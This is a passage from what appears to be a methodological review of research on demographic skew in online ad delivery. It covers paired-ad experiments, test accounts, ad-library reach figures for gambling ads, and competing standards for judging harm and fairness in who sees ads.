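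Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Requests go through a national regulator and must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and give examples of what researchers can request, including data on ad targeting, ad prices and individual users' exposure to content.

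This lets researchers ask for the data but doesn't guarantee that they will get them. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and it is likely to make that claim about auction logs and prediction models. Data obtained under the law would also do little to explain the Australian and American results, since the law covers risks in the EU. A European panel could make better use of it by asking participants for permission to link their recorded ads to the platform's data on the same auctions.

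## What paired-ad experiments add

In a paired-ad experiment, researchers buy both ads themselves, so they can keep the audience, budget, goal and running hours the same and change only one feature. In a panel study, they have to work out what other advertisers did.

Suppose the fishing tackle shop runs its usual ad alongside one for garden tools. Men make up 60 per cent of the tackle ad's audience and 45 per cent of the garden ad's. Both ads faced the same conditions so, chance aside, the 15-point difference must come from how the delivery system responded to them. The 60 per cent figure alone would not show this, because more men may have been online that day or other advertisers may have bid more for women.

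With this design, the gap can't be caused by the advertiser's targeting or by differences in how much time men and women spend on the platform. It could still come from a real difference in interest, which would also produce a gap if the platform predicted clicks accurately.

### The first experiments on Facebook

The method goes back to the 2019 paper by Ali and colleagues, who spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads. To test Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach, they first ran identical ads with daily budget limits from $1 to $50. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were over 55 per cent men, and the most expensive reached audiences that were under 45 per cent men. In all their later tests, they gave the ads being compared the same budget.

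For many of the tests, the team generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. By using separate lists, the team could run several copies of an ad without the copies bidding against each other.

An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 per cent men on average, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 per cent women. When the ads had only their website links, with no text and a blank picture, the audience was 48 per cent men for the bodybuilding ad and 40 per cent men for the cosmetics ad. Adding the headline and text changed little, but adding the picture restored nearly the whole gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures six and a half hours into a run, the gender split reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before.

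The speed of that change suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures without waiting for users to react. To test this, the team made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still contained the original picture. Among all US users, men made up about 60 per cent of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45 per cent for the invisible "female" ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Viewers could not have caused that gap by reacting to pictures they couldn't see. The software could still have learned from earlier clicks on similar pictures, so the result doesn't show whether its predictions were accurate.

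Facebook reports the gender and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race. North Carolina's voter records list race, so the team built an audience of 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state. Someone who saw the ad in Raleigh was therefore very probably white.

But people in Raleigh might like an ad more than people in Charlotte do, whatever their race, so the team ran every housing ad a second time with the regions swapped. If 60 per cent of an ad's audience lived in the first set of regions regardless of race, the estimated white share of the audience would be 60 per cent in the first run and 40 per cent in the second, and the average of the two, 50 per cent, would be correct.

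The job tests covered eleven occupations, with five pictures for each. All the ads had the same target audience and budget. The users who saw the ads for lumber jobs were over 90 per cent men and over 70 per cent white, while those who saw the ads for janitors were over 65 per cent women and over 75 per cent Black.

Which housing ad looks skewed depends on the baseline. An ad for luxury rentals had an audience that was about 73 per cent Black, and one for cheap houses to buy had an audience that was about 51 per cent Black. Compared with an even split, the luxury ad looks skewed. But a generic ad that ran at the same time and did not mention housing also reached an audience that was over 70 per cent Black. Compared with that ad, the cheap-house ad reached unusually few Black users.

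### Jobs and colleges with similar requirements

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. US law lets employers advertise according to genuine job requirements, so this argument matters legally as well as statistically.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements but different gender mixes. For example, delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's are mostly men, and those for the grocery service Instacart are mostly women. Anyone qualified for one job is probably qualified for the other, so differences in qualifications should affect both ads equally. The researchers found a significant gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but did not find one on LinkedIn.

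The LinkedIn result does not show that delivery there was even. If each ad reaches 1,000 people and about half are women, a difference smaller than about 4 percentage points will usually not be statistically significant. Pairing jobs that require the same qualifications also doesn't rule out differences in interest. Women may prefer to work for Instacart, perhaps because they know other women who do, and their clicks could then lead the platform to show them more of Instacart's ads.

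The same team applied the idea to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at American for-profit colleges and 14 per cent at public ones. For-profit colleges have a record of recruiting heavily among racial minorities, and their graduates can have poor earnings prospects. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted a large share of applicants. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 per cent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 per cent are.

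With neutral pictures and text, the for-profit ad reached a larger proportion of Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was significant in two. The skew grew when the researchers used ads like those the colleges run. The neutral version is better evidence about the platform because it leaves out the colleges' choice of pictures and text. But even the neutral ads named the colleges, and Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college could make its ad more relevant to some users.

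The job-ad results from 2019 and 2021 also come from older versions of Facebook's delivery system. Meta has since begun adjusting the delivery of housing, job and credit ads to reduce such skews, but not the delivery of education ads.

### When researchers have to guess race

Only a few US states record race in their public voter files. Elsewhere, researchers can infer it from a person's surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) tested BISG on 100,000 North Carolina voters. They labelled a person Black or white if BISG gave that race a probability above one half. Of the people labelled Black, 47 per cent were white and 3 per cent belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14 per cent were Black.

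One worked example uses an audience of 30,000, half labelled Black and half white. The first ad has a built-in skew and reaches 5.7 per cent of Black people and 7.3 per cent of white people. The second reaches 6.5 per cent of everyone.

Because only half of the people labelled Black are Black, the first ad reaches the two labelled groups at these rates:

labelled Black: 0.50 × 5.7% + 0.50 × 7.3% = 6.5%

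labelled white: 0.14 × 5.7% + 0.86 × 7.3% = 7.1%

The true gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points shrinks to 0.6 because each labelled group includes people of different races. The second ad has no true gap and still shows none. Wrong labels therefore make a real skew look smaller but do not create a false one, provided that delivery depends on people's true race and not on whatever caused the labelling mistakes.

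To correct for this, the researchers first estimate the error rates on people whose race they know, ideally from the population they plan to advertise to. The two equations above then have two unknowns, the true delivery rates, and solving them amounts to:

true gap = measured gap ÷ (Black share of those labelled Black − Black share of those labelled white)

In this example, that is 0.6 ÷ (0.50 − 0.14), or about 1.7 points. The researchers use the true rates to estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad, then compare the two ads as usual.

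| | True race | Inferred race | Inferred race, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of first ad's audience | 43.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Black share of second ad's audience | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Difference, in points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Z score | 4.07 | 1.39 | 3.73 |

The Z score is the difference divided by its standard error, and a score above 1.64 counts as significant. The corrected shares are lower because only a third of the supposedly balanced audience is really Black.

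The correction gives a better estimate of the size of the skew, but it does not strengthen the evidence that a skew exists. It multiplies the measured difference by about 2.5 and should multiply the random error by the same amount, which would leave the Z score near 1.4. The published Z score of 3.73 comes from treating the corrected counts as observed counts. By a rough calculation, this test would find a skew in about 20 to 25 per cent of audits where none existed, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for uncertainty in the error rates, and they tested the method only on simulated ads.

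More data would help, but matching the Z score of 4.07 with inferred race would take nearly nine times as many recipients as with true race. Raising the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the labels, cutting the proportion of white people among those labelled Black from 47 to 38 per cent, but it also excludes everyone whose name and address are less informative.

### How the evidence differs from a panel's

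A paired experiment can show that ad delivery causes a difference in who sees an ad, but not how often people see ads skewed in that way. The lumber ads reached mostly men, but that result doesn't show how many real lumber ads run on Facebook or who sees them. Ali and colleagues make the same point about their own ads. A real employer may have a larger budget, a different goal and years of data about past applicants.

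Some of the most worrying panel findings would also be hard to test this way. The US panel found that clickbait and deceptive ads made up a larger share of the ads older people saw, but researchers cannot ethically buy scam ads to find out why. Ali and colleagues linked every ad to a genuine site and ran most of their tests on harmless subjects such as music and cosmetics.

A paired-ad experiment measures the difference between two ads, so any skew they share cancels out. If Facebook showed every driving job mainly to men, the Domino's and Instacart ads might both have audiences that are 70 per cent men, and the experiment would find no difference. A panel could detect that pattern, since it records a person's whole feed and shows whether women see fewer job ads of every kind. The default-targeting test on the US panel comes closest to combining the two approaches, but the ads it compares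 still differ in content, budget and timing.

Paired-ad experiments can cover more people than browser panels, since a modest budget is enough to reach thousands of people. They also include people using the phone app, whom the panels miss. But researchers must trust the platform's counts, and they can study only the traits that the platform reports or that they can link to a region, whereas panels can ask people about their education, income and work.

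### Automated test accounts

The TikTok audit in *The DSA's Blind Spot* paired users instead of ads. Each pair was two automated accounts with the same gender and interest, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The team dropped politics as an interest, which left six accounts covering beauty, fitness and gaming. For ten days in December 2025, the accounts connected from German IP addresses for an hour a day, liked videos about their interest and skipped the rest.

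The adult fitness account received 301 ads that advertisers had paid TikTok to show, and the minor's account received none. For gaming, the figures were about 208 and 7. For beauty, the minor's account received more of these ads than the adult's, 21 compared with 6. It also received 140 unlabelled promotional posts, such as influencers' endorsements, and 92 per cent of them were about beauty.

Test accounts hold behaviour fixed, which a panel cannot do. The fitness and gaming gaps are large enough to suggest that stated age affects delivery of paid ads. But the study used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so a quirk of a single account could look like an effect of age. Its significance tests treat each ad as an independent observation, although ads shown to the same account depend on each other. New accounts with a single interest also cannot show how many ads real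 teenagers see.

### Testing the gambling gap

In the Australian panel, gambling ads' share of all ads seen was 2.25 times as high for men as for similar women. A paired experiment could measure how large a gap ad delivery produces when the advertiser does not target by age or gender.

The result would depend on the comparison ad. A bookmaker's ad with football odds differs from a supermarket's ad in two ways, because it involves both gambling and football. Adding a third ad, for a news preview of the same match, would separate them. All three should run at the same time, with the same budget and goal, to all Australian adults on the platform. If the supermarket ad reached equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of 2.25 would correspond to an audience of 69 per cent men (2.25 ÷ 3.25). Some possible results are:

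| Supermarket ad, men | Match preview, men | Bookmaker's ad, men | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 69% | Delivery responds to the gambling content |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | Delivery responds to football |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Delivery does not create a gap for this ad |

The last result would point to real bookmakers' targeting, their customer lists or features of their ads that the experiment did not copy. About 2,100 recipients per ad would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two ads. Using several pictures for each ad would keep the result from depending on one photograph.

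Researchers could run the set twice, once to reach as many people as possible and once to get clicks, to help show whether click predictions matter. They could also compare Meta's automatic audience setting with a strict one to see whether automation widens the gap.

The experiment would show gambling ads to people who might be harmed by them. A bookmaker or regulator could reduce that risk by having the test ads replace part of an existing campaign. Researchers could also try nearly transparent pictures of betting slips, if Meta's software still detects them as it did in 2019. That would test how the software responds to gambling images without showing people a visible gambling ad.

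The panel's gap between job seekers and full-time workers would be much harder to test, because Meta does not report employment status. Labelling everyone in high-unemployment postcodes as a job seeker would be far less accurate than the labels used for race. If 12 per cent of people in those postcodes were looking for work, against 4 per cent elsewhere, the measured gap would be 8 per cent of the true one. A usable test would need volunteers who state their employment status and let researchers upload their contact details. At the 6.5 per cent delivery rate in the race example, reaching 2,100 of them with each ad would take about 32,000 volunteers.

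## Delivery figures published by platforms

Platforms hold a record of who saw every ad, and some publish part of it. An *ad library* is a public, searchable list of the ads a platform has run. For some ads, Meta's library also gives the number of accounts that saw the ad, by gender and age band. These counts cover the whole platform, including the phone app, so researchers don't need to recruit volunteers or run their own ads.

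### What a library contains

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Additional online advertising transparency*, requires the largest platforms to keep a library of the ads they show. Each entry must include at least the ad's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria the advertiser used to target or exclude groups, and the total number of people it reached. The entry must stay up until a year after the ad last ran.

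Meta publishes a breakdown by age and gender even when an ad was open to everyone, which the article does not require. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that Google's library has no demographic figures and that the libraries of X and Snapchat did not work when it tested them.

What Meta publishes depends on the country and the kind of ad:

| Ads | Reach by age and gender | Kept for |
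|---|---|---|
| All ads shown in the EU or UK | Yes | One year |
| Political and social-issue ads in countries such as Australia and Brazil | Yes | Seven years |
| Other ads outside the EU and UK | No | Only while running |

Open Rights Group's *Meta Requires More Transparency About Anti-Gambling Ads Than Gambling Ads* criticised Meta for publishing the age and gender of UK audiences for ads warning about gambling, which it classed as political, but not for ads promoting it. Meta now lists this breakdown as available for any ad delivered in the UK, but no British law requires it, so Meta could presumably withdraw it.

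Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025 because of a new regulation, as Sours (2025) explains in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*. Indicator reported that Google did the same and deleted its archive of past EU political ads without warning. Researchers who rely on an ad library should therefore save their own copies.

Even in the EU, Meta's ad library entries leave out much of what researchers would want. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, an item-by-item check of the library, found that they omit spending, clicks and any location below country level, and include only some of the advertiser's targeting criteria. Meta offers approved researchers a fuller record of targeting, but only for political ads, and it announced in *Ad Targeting dataset* that it would pause new applications from 19 December 2025.

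### Gambling ads in Ireland

In *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched Meta's ad library for all 88 companies with an Irish remote betting licence and found ads from only 24. In January and February 2025 they collected up to 20 of the most recent ads from each of these companies, 411 in total, and recorded the targeted ages and genders and the number of accounts reached.

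The next table splits the results by the advertiser's gender setting. The paper gives the number of men reached by ads open to all genders but not the number of women. Ads restricted to men should reach almost no women, so the table counts every woman reached under the open ads.

| Gender setting | Ads | Men reached (millions) | Women reached (millions) | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 91 | 1.73 | 0 (assumed) | – |
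| All genders, or no setting | 320 | 10.96 | 5.46 | 2.0 |
| Women only | 0 | – | – | – |
| All ads | 411 | 12.69 | 5.46 | 2.3 |

The ratio of 2.3 in the paper's title includes the men-only ads. For the ads that women were also eligible to see, which are the ones relevant to delivery, the ratio was 2.0, with men making up 67 per cent of the accounts reached. Explicit gender targeting therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

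Meta's delivery system does not necessarily explain the rest, because interest targeting, customer lists and higher bids for men can all skew an ad that is open to all genders, and the library does not show all these choices. Petrovskaya and colleagues plausibly suggest that delivery algorithms produce strong male exposure without much male-only targeting. They also conclude that the industry is "actively aiming to recruit male gamblers", but this is hard to establish from a sample in which 78 per cent of the ads had no gender restriction.

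The ratio also lacks a baseline. If women were 52 per cent of Meta's Irish users, reaching two men for every woman would mean reaching men at 2.2 times the rate for women. Researchers could get a rough baseline from the library by collecting supermarket or phone company ads with the same age and gender settings. If men were 45 per cent of the accounts those ads reached, their 67 per cent share for the gambling ads would be 22 percentage points higher.

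The gender gap was widest among young adults:

| Age | Men reached (millions) | Women reached (millions) | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 3.1 |
| 25–34 | 4.52 | 1.66 | 2.7 |
| 35–44 | 3.16 | 1.49 | 2.1 |
| 45–54 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 55–64 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 65 and over | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.7 |

Part of this pattern comes from targeting. Advertisers restricted 31 per cent of the 180 ads with a minimum age of 18 to men, compared with 16 per cent of the other ads. The low totals for people under 25 are also partly due to advertisers, because nearly half the ads (196) had a minimum age of 25 or more. So the finding that people aged 25 to 34 were reached most often, which the paper emphasises, reflects both advertisers' age limits and delivery.

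The sample was capped at 20 ads per company, so a bookmaker with hundreds of ads has no more weight than one with 20. It also included ads that were still running, whose viewer counts were not yet final. Copying figures by hand caused errors. In three rounds of checks, agreement with a second person on the numbers (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.59 and 0.79, below the team's standard of 0.8, so the first author rechecked the whole dataset against screenshots.

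### Why reach cannot be added up

An ad's reach counts each account once, however many times the ad was shown to it. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games*, a study of Belgian ads, notes that Meta has not publicly explained how long an ad must be on screen to count. One person can also be counted twice, because Meta treats a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts as one only if the person has linked them, according to a Meta explanation quoted by Social Media Today.

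The most widely seen ad in the Irish sample came from the bookmaker Betfair and described its safer gambling tools over footage that included slot machines. It reached 1,320,179 accounts, equal to about 26 per cent of Ireland's population of 5.15 million. Each account counts only once per ad, so 26 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who saw it.

The total for all 411 ads is about 18.4 million, more than three times the population, because someone who saw 12 of the ads counts 12 times. The paper's results section says nobody can tell how often this happened, but its discussion wrongly calls the total "unique users". The University of Cambridge announcement also wrongly describes the 6.2 million for people aged 25 to 34 as impressions. The number of impressions must be higher, unless nobody saw the same ad twice.

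A sum like this cannot give a group's coverage (the proportion who saw at least one ad) or its average intensity (the number of ads seen per user). Suppose a town has 100 male and 100 female users, and a bookmaker runs two ads there:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the first ad | 40 | 30 |
| Reached by the second ad | 40 | 30 |
| Summed reach | 80 | 60 |
| Who saw the second ad | The same 40 men | 30 different women |
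| Times each viewer saw each ad | 1 | 3 |
| Coverage | 40% | 60% |
| Average intensity | 0.8 | 1.8 |

More of the women than the men saw a gambling ad, and women saw more than twice as many in total. But the library would show only the first two rows, and their sum suggests that men were more exposed, by a ratio of 1.33. With different overlaps and repeats, the same two rows could also describe a town where men were ahead on both measures.

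The coverage of a set of ads is at least the reach of the most widely seen ad and at most the sum of every ad's reach. If each account is counted as one person, the five most widely seen Irish ads, with a summed reach of 3.7 million, together reached between 26 and 72 per cent of the population. Dividing a group's summed reach by its number of users gives the average number of different ads each user saw. This is a minimum for average intensity, but the library does not include the number of users in each group.

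### Users with no gender label

Meta had no gender for 1.4 per cent of the Irish total, which is too few to matter. Men's share would be 69 per cent if all those accounts belonged to women and 70 per cent if all belonged to men. The problem is larger on Google Search, because many people search without logging in. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown, partly by inferring gender from their browsing. Corpus and Koenecke note that people without a label are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, or to be non-binary. Ignoring them could therefore leave out people a public service particularly wants to reach.

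The state agency in their study ran two Google Search campaigns for its small-business website, which they examined from April to November 2024. These figures came from the agency's own advertising account, which shows impressions and spending that a public library does not. The campaigns had identical settings except for the goal. One asked Google for as many clicks as possible, and the other for as many conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the site. Corpus and Koenecke measured the gender split as:

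male share = impressions for users labelled male ÷ impressions for users labelled male or female

The agency wanted a male share of 0.5. The male share was 0.550 in the click campaign (99 per cent interval 0.548 to 0.554) and 0.486 in the conversion campaign (0.480 to 0.491). Men clicked on ads in the click campaign at a higher rate than women, while women were marginally more likely to convert in the conversion campaign. The advertiser's choice of goal can apparently shift the male share of the audience by about six percentage points without any demographic targeting.

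The formula leaves out users of unknown gender, who could change the result. Suppose a campaign has 4,400 impressions for men, 3,600 for women and 2,000 for unknown users. The measured male share is 0.55. If 30 per cent of the unknown impressions went to men, the true share would be 0.50, and if 70 per cent did, it would be 0.58. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several such splits and found their estimates mostly robust. But in the main simulations of the click campaign, men made up at least half of the unknown group, so those simulations do not cover a mostly female group.

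To correct the skew, the researchers tried a *budget split*, which replaces one campaign with separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Google does not let advertisers target only users whose gender is unknown, but it does let them combine these users with men or women. The team therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in early 2025. One pair grouped unknown users with men, and the other grouped them with women. Men's and women's campaigns received equal budgets.

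| Targeting | Male share, click campaign | Male share, conversion campaign | Cost per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 0.550 | 0.486 | Lowest |
| One gender plus unknown users | 0.547 | 0.494 | In between |
| One gender only | 0.522 | 0.526 | Highest |

Corpus and Koenecke recommend the version with unknown users as a middle ground between skew and cost, but the evidence that it reduces skew is weak. In the click campaign, its interval runs from 0.533 to 0.561, which includes the original 0.550. They estimate that at the original campaign's scale, it would have reached about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 more for single-gender targeting. The original campaigns also ran at a different time of year, so even a clear change might have had another cause.

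Single-gender targeting made a measurable difference to the click campaign, but it excluded users of unknown gender and pushed the conversion campaign too far towards men, probably because impressions for women cost more and equal budgets therefore bought fewer of them. Suppose 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $12 for women. Splitting $220 equally buys 11,000 impressions for men and about 9,200 for women, a male share of 0.545. Spending $100 on men and $120 on women buys 10,000 of each. An agency using this method would have to keep adjusting the budgets as prices change, and would pay more for the same number of impressions.

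### Libraries and panels compared

A library's big advantage over a panel is scale. The Betfair ad alone reached about 1,500 times as many accounts as the Australian panel has members, so chance has almost no effect on its gender split. Researchers can also look up ads that no volunteer saw, and they avoid the bias of studying only people who agree to install a plugin.

Meta's EU figures cover only age, gender and country. The Australian panel's largest gaps in gambling ads were by schooling and employment, and researchers cannot measure either gap with an ad library. The library also has no records of individuals, so researchers cannot control for other traits, measure how concentrated exposure is or calculate gambling's share of the ads a person sees.

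Researchers must also trust the platform's labels and arithmetic. In the Irish data, the figures for men, women and unknown users add up to about 20,000 more than the printed total, and Petrovskaya and colleagues could not establish why such discrepancies arise. Political labels depend on advertisers declaring their ads. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* cites an estimate that Meta's systems miss 92.3 per cent of undeclared political ads in the EU, though a panel's plugin records these ads like any others.

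The two methods roughly agree on gambling ads and gender. Men in the Australian panel saw 1.9 times as many gambling ads per week as women, and Irish gambling ads open to all genders reached twice as many men as women. The measures and countries differ, but the Irish result makes it less likely that the Australian gap comes only from an unusual set of volunteers. Nobody can check the Australian figures directly, because Meta's *Ad Library API* excludes ads that never reached the EU unless they are about politics or social issues.

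Researchers with a panel in an EU country could make that check by comparing the panel's age and gender split for each gambling ad with the split in the library. Large mismatches would reveal a problem with the sample or the recording. A close match would be reassuring about the panel's data on age and gender, but the panel could still have the wrong proportion of graduates or job seekers.

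## When unequal exposure counts as harm or discrimination

Whether a skew in ad exposure wrongs anyone depends partly on what the ads do to people and how exposure ought to be distributed, so even a perfect measurement of the skew cannot show this on its own. In their Australian study, Chen and colleagues name two possible complaints. *Opportunity exclusion* means that some groups systematically see fewer ads for things that could improve their lives. They test for this using education and career ads. *Inappropriate targeting* means that vulnerable people see disproportionately many ads that could harm or exploit them, for which they use gambling, alcohol and political ads.

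### What each complaint assumes

If women see half as many ads for electrical apprenticeships as men do, calling this exclusion assumes that the apprenticeships are worth having, that the women could take one up, and that at least some of those who missed the ad did not hear about the apprenticeships elsewhere. The skew does women little harm if every school leaver gets a letter about the apprenticeships, but it could harm them a lot if the employer advertises only on Facebook.

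Claims of inappropriate targeting require more assumptions about how people react to ads. If job seekers see three times as many gambling ads as people in work, the difference harms them only if the ads lead some of them to gamble more. The ads also have to reach the people at risk, and a high average for job seekers could come mostly from a few who bet small sums they can afford. The ads can do the same harm whether or not anyone deliberately aimed them at job seekers.

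The two complaints also need different remedies. A platform can close a gap in job ads by showing women more of them, but closing a gap in gambling ads the same way would leave women worse off. For harmful ads, the amount matters as well as the difference between groups, because if every group saw 50 gambling ads a week, there would be no skew but people could still be harmed.

Political ads are hard to place under either complaint. Chen and colleagues treat them as risky because they can manipulate voters or give some campaigns more persuasive reach than others. They are concerned that job seekers see more of these ads, since people without work may be especially sensitive to policy promises. But political ads also tell people what a party proposes, and if job seekers had seen fewer, a critic could have said the parties were ignoring them. The difference in exposure isn't evidence for or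 against the platform without a standard for what would be fair.

### Similar ratios, different verdicts

The adjusted ratios of men's exposure to women's are almost the same for gambling ads (2.25) and alcohol ads (2.19), but Chen and colleagues interpret the gambling skew as "clear inequities" and the alcohol skew as "audience interest". They distinguish the two because the alcohol skew follows established drinking habits, while gambling exposure also follows risk factors such as unemployment.

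A reason like this has to be applied to both products in the same way. The table tries four possible rules.

| Rule: a gap is a problem if the group... | Men, gambling ads | Men, alcohol ads | Job seekers, gambling ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees more ads for a risky product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| sees more than its habits would predict | Depends how much men gamble | Depends how much men drink | Depends how much job seekers gamble |
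| is at higher risk of harm from the product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| is socially or economically disadvantaged | No | No | Yes |

Men are more likely than women to have gambling problems and to drink heavily. According to the University of Cambridge announcement of the Irish ad-library study, problem gambling affects 1.3 per cent of men aged 25 to 34 and 0.2 per cent of women. The gender gaps in exposure to gambling and alcohol ads would therefore be unacceptable under a rule based on risk, but might be acceptable under one based on habits.

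Only the rule about disadvantage clearly distinguishes gambling ads from alcohol ads, based on the gaps by schooling and employment. The men's ratio of 2.25 is not evidence of inequity under that rule, even though the gender gaps are the study's most secure results. The case depends instead on the gambling gaps for early school leavers and job seekers, which both lose statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence still gives reason to worry about people out of work, but not enough to call the inequity "clear".

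The conclusion about alcohol ads depends on the absence of a similar pattern. Education made little difference to the weekly averages for alcohol ads, and no employment group differed significantly from full-time workers in the regression. But there were only 34 job seekers. If their estimate was as imprecise for alcohol as for gambling, alcohol's share of their ads could have been twice that of full-time workers without the difference being statistically significant.

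Chen and colleagues also offer harmless explanations for differences in who sees education and career ads. They say it is expected that people aged 18 to 24 saw more of them, because young people are more likely to take up education. Part-time workers may have more time to train, and retired people have less need for a career. These explanations are plausible, but similar ones could excuse real exclusion. If employers avoided applicants over 55, a platform could say that job ads are less relevant to that age group.

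Other results fit the explanation less well. People earning A$52,000 to A$64,999 had a rate 28 per cent below that of the top income bracket, which the paper describes as "slightly lower" exposure. That gap may be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Postgraduates saw proportionally more of these ads than people with a bachelor's degree, and that difference remains significant after the correction. Postgraduates may be more interested in further study, or the ads may favour people who have already had more opportunities.

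The team set part of its standard in advance by defining the two complaints and choosing the risky categories from public policy and earlier research. But the definition of inappropriate targeting refers to "vulnerable populations" without listing them, and neither definition includes a minimum gap, so the researchers had to decide which gaps counted after seeing them. Before anyone analysed the ads, a stricter audit would use health surveys to list the groups most at risk from each product, choose a minimum ratio (say 1.25), and state what result would clear the platform. Men would probably be on the list for both gambling and alcohol.

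### From seeing an ad to placing a bet

The Colorado panel of 419 users gives some evidence of what happens after people see gambling ads. Vargo and co-authors reported in October 2026 that some of these users received 50 or more gambling ads a week. When an ad came after a day without gambling activity, such activity followed within 24 hours in 8.3 per cent of cases.

This does not mean that the ads caused 8.3 per cent of people to gamble. Someone who gambles on one day in 12, whatever ads they see, would produce the same figure. Researchers would need to compare it with how often the same people gambled after a quiet day when they saw no gambling ad. If they did so 5 per cent of the time, ads would at least be associated with more gambling, but at 8.3 per cent there would be no association.

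The figure also counts ads rather than people, so those who see more ads influence it more. Suppose one man saw 50 of the ads and 49 other people saw one each. If he gambled after 16 per cent of his ads and the others after 0.5 per cent of theirs, the combined figure would be 8.3 per cent, even though he did nearly all the gambling.

Even a difference between days with and without ads could be misleading because of *retargeting*, showing ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser. For example, a man who bets every Saturday might visit a bookmaker's website and then see its ads in his feed over the following week. He does not gamble on Friday, sees an ad on Saturday morning and bets that afternoon. He would have bet anyway, and he saw the ad because of his betting habit.

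Looking only at ads that follow a quiet day removes the simplest form of this problem, in which a gambling session on Monday leads to more ads and more gambling on Tuesday. It does not remove the effects of a weekly gambling habit or of a football final, which may lead bookmakers to advertise and people to bet on the same day.

Random assignment deals with both problems. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026) describes an experiment with 227 Australians who regularly bet on sports or races. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to opt out of emails, texts and push notifications from every betting company they used, while the others kept receiving them. Over two weeks, the group that opted out placed 23 per cent fewer bets, spent 39 per cent less and reported 67 per cent fewer short-term harms.

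These effects may be overstated. The participants reported their own betting and knew whether they had opted out. The opt-out group also had to prove they had opted out, and it ended up with 96 people, compared with 131 in the other group. If some people dropped out because this was too much trouble, those who remained may have been more determined to cut down. Messages sent directly to account holders may also be more persuasive than ads in a social media feed.

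But the experiment weakens one defence of retargeting, that it only reaches people who already gamble. All the participants were regular bettors, and just over half were in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard scale. Stopping the marketing still seems to have reduced their gambling. People can be shown more ads because they bet, and those ads can make their habit worse.

Evidence about whole populations is harder to interpret. Vargo, Hopp and colleagues used Google searches about gambling problems as a proxy for addiction in *From Ads to Addiction*. Searches rose with spending on gambling ads, particularly after the 2018 legalisation of sports betting in the United States, but whether gambling was legal made no significant difference. However, a memo from a public policy programme, University of Michigan STPP (2026), reports that searches for help rose 23 per cent above the expected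 level after legalisation, with the largest jumps when online sportsbooks opened.

The two findings may be compatible. Legalisation brings more advertising, so an analysis that accounts for ad spending could find little separate effect of legalisation. Searches are also an imperfect proxy, because gambling ads often mention helplines and could prompt people to look for one. Practice Source's *Australia*, a summary of a policy briefing on gambling advertising, describes the research as supporting a strong causal relationship between advertising, gambling and harm. The opt-out experiment supports that view for direct marketing, but the Colorado figure of 8.3 per cent would not be enough to establish it for ads in a feed.

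### What a fair distribution would be

People who agree about the effects of an ad can still disagree about who should see it. One view is that every group should have equal exposure. Equal exposure suits information that everyone is entitled to, such as information about public benefits. Corpus and Koenecke cite a Californian campaign for a nutrition programme whose ads consistently reached too few Spanish speakers, which could widen existing gaps in who gets help. Equal exposure also avoids using people's past clicks to decide what they deserve to hear about.

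Equal exposure offers less protection against harmful products. Suppose a gambling ad is twice as likely to harm a job seeker as someone in work, perhaps because the job seeker can't absorb the losses. If both groups see the same number of ads, job seekers suffer twice the harm. They would have to see half as many for the harm to be equal.

Another view is that exposure should follow interest. Most people would rather see ads for things they might buy, and few would object if anglers saw more ads for fishing tackle. The Australian study's conclusion about alcohol ads relies on this standard. But the standard works badly for addictive products. A person with a gambling problem may click on more betting ads than anyone else, so a system that follows interest would show the most betting ads to the people most likely to be harmed by them.

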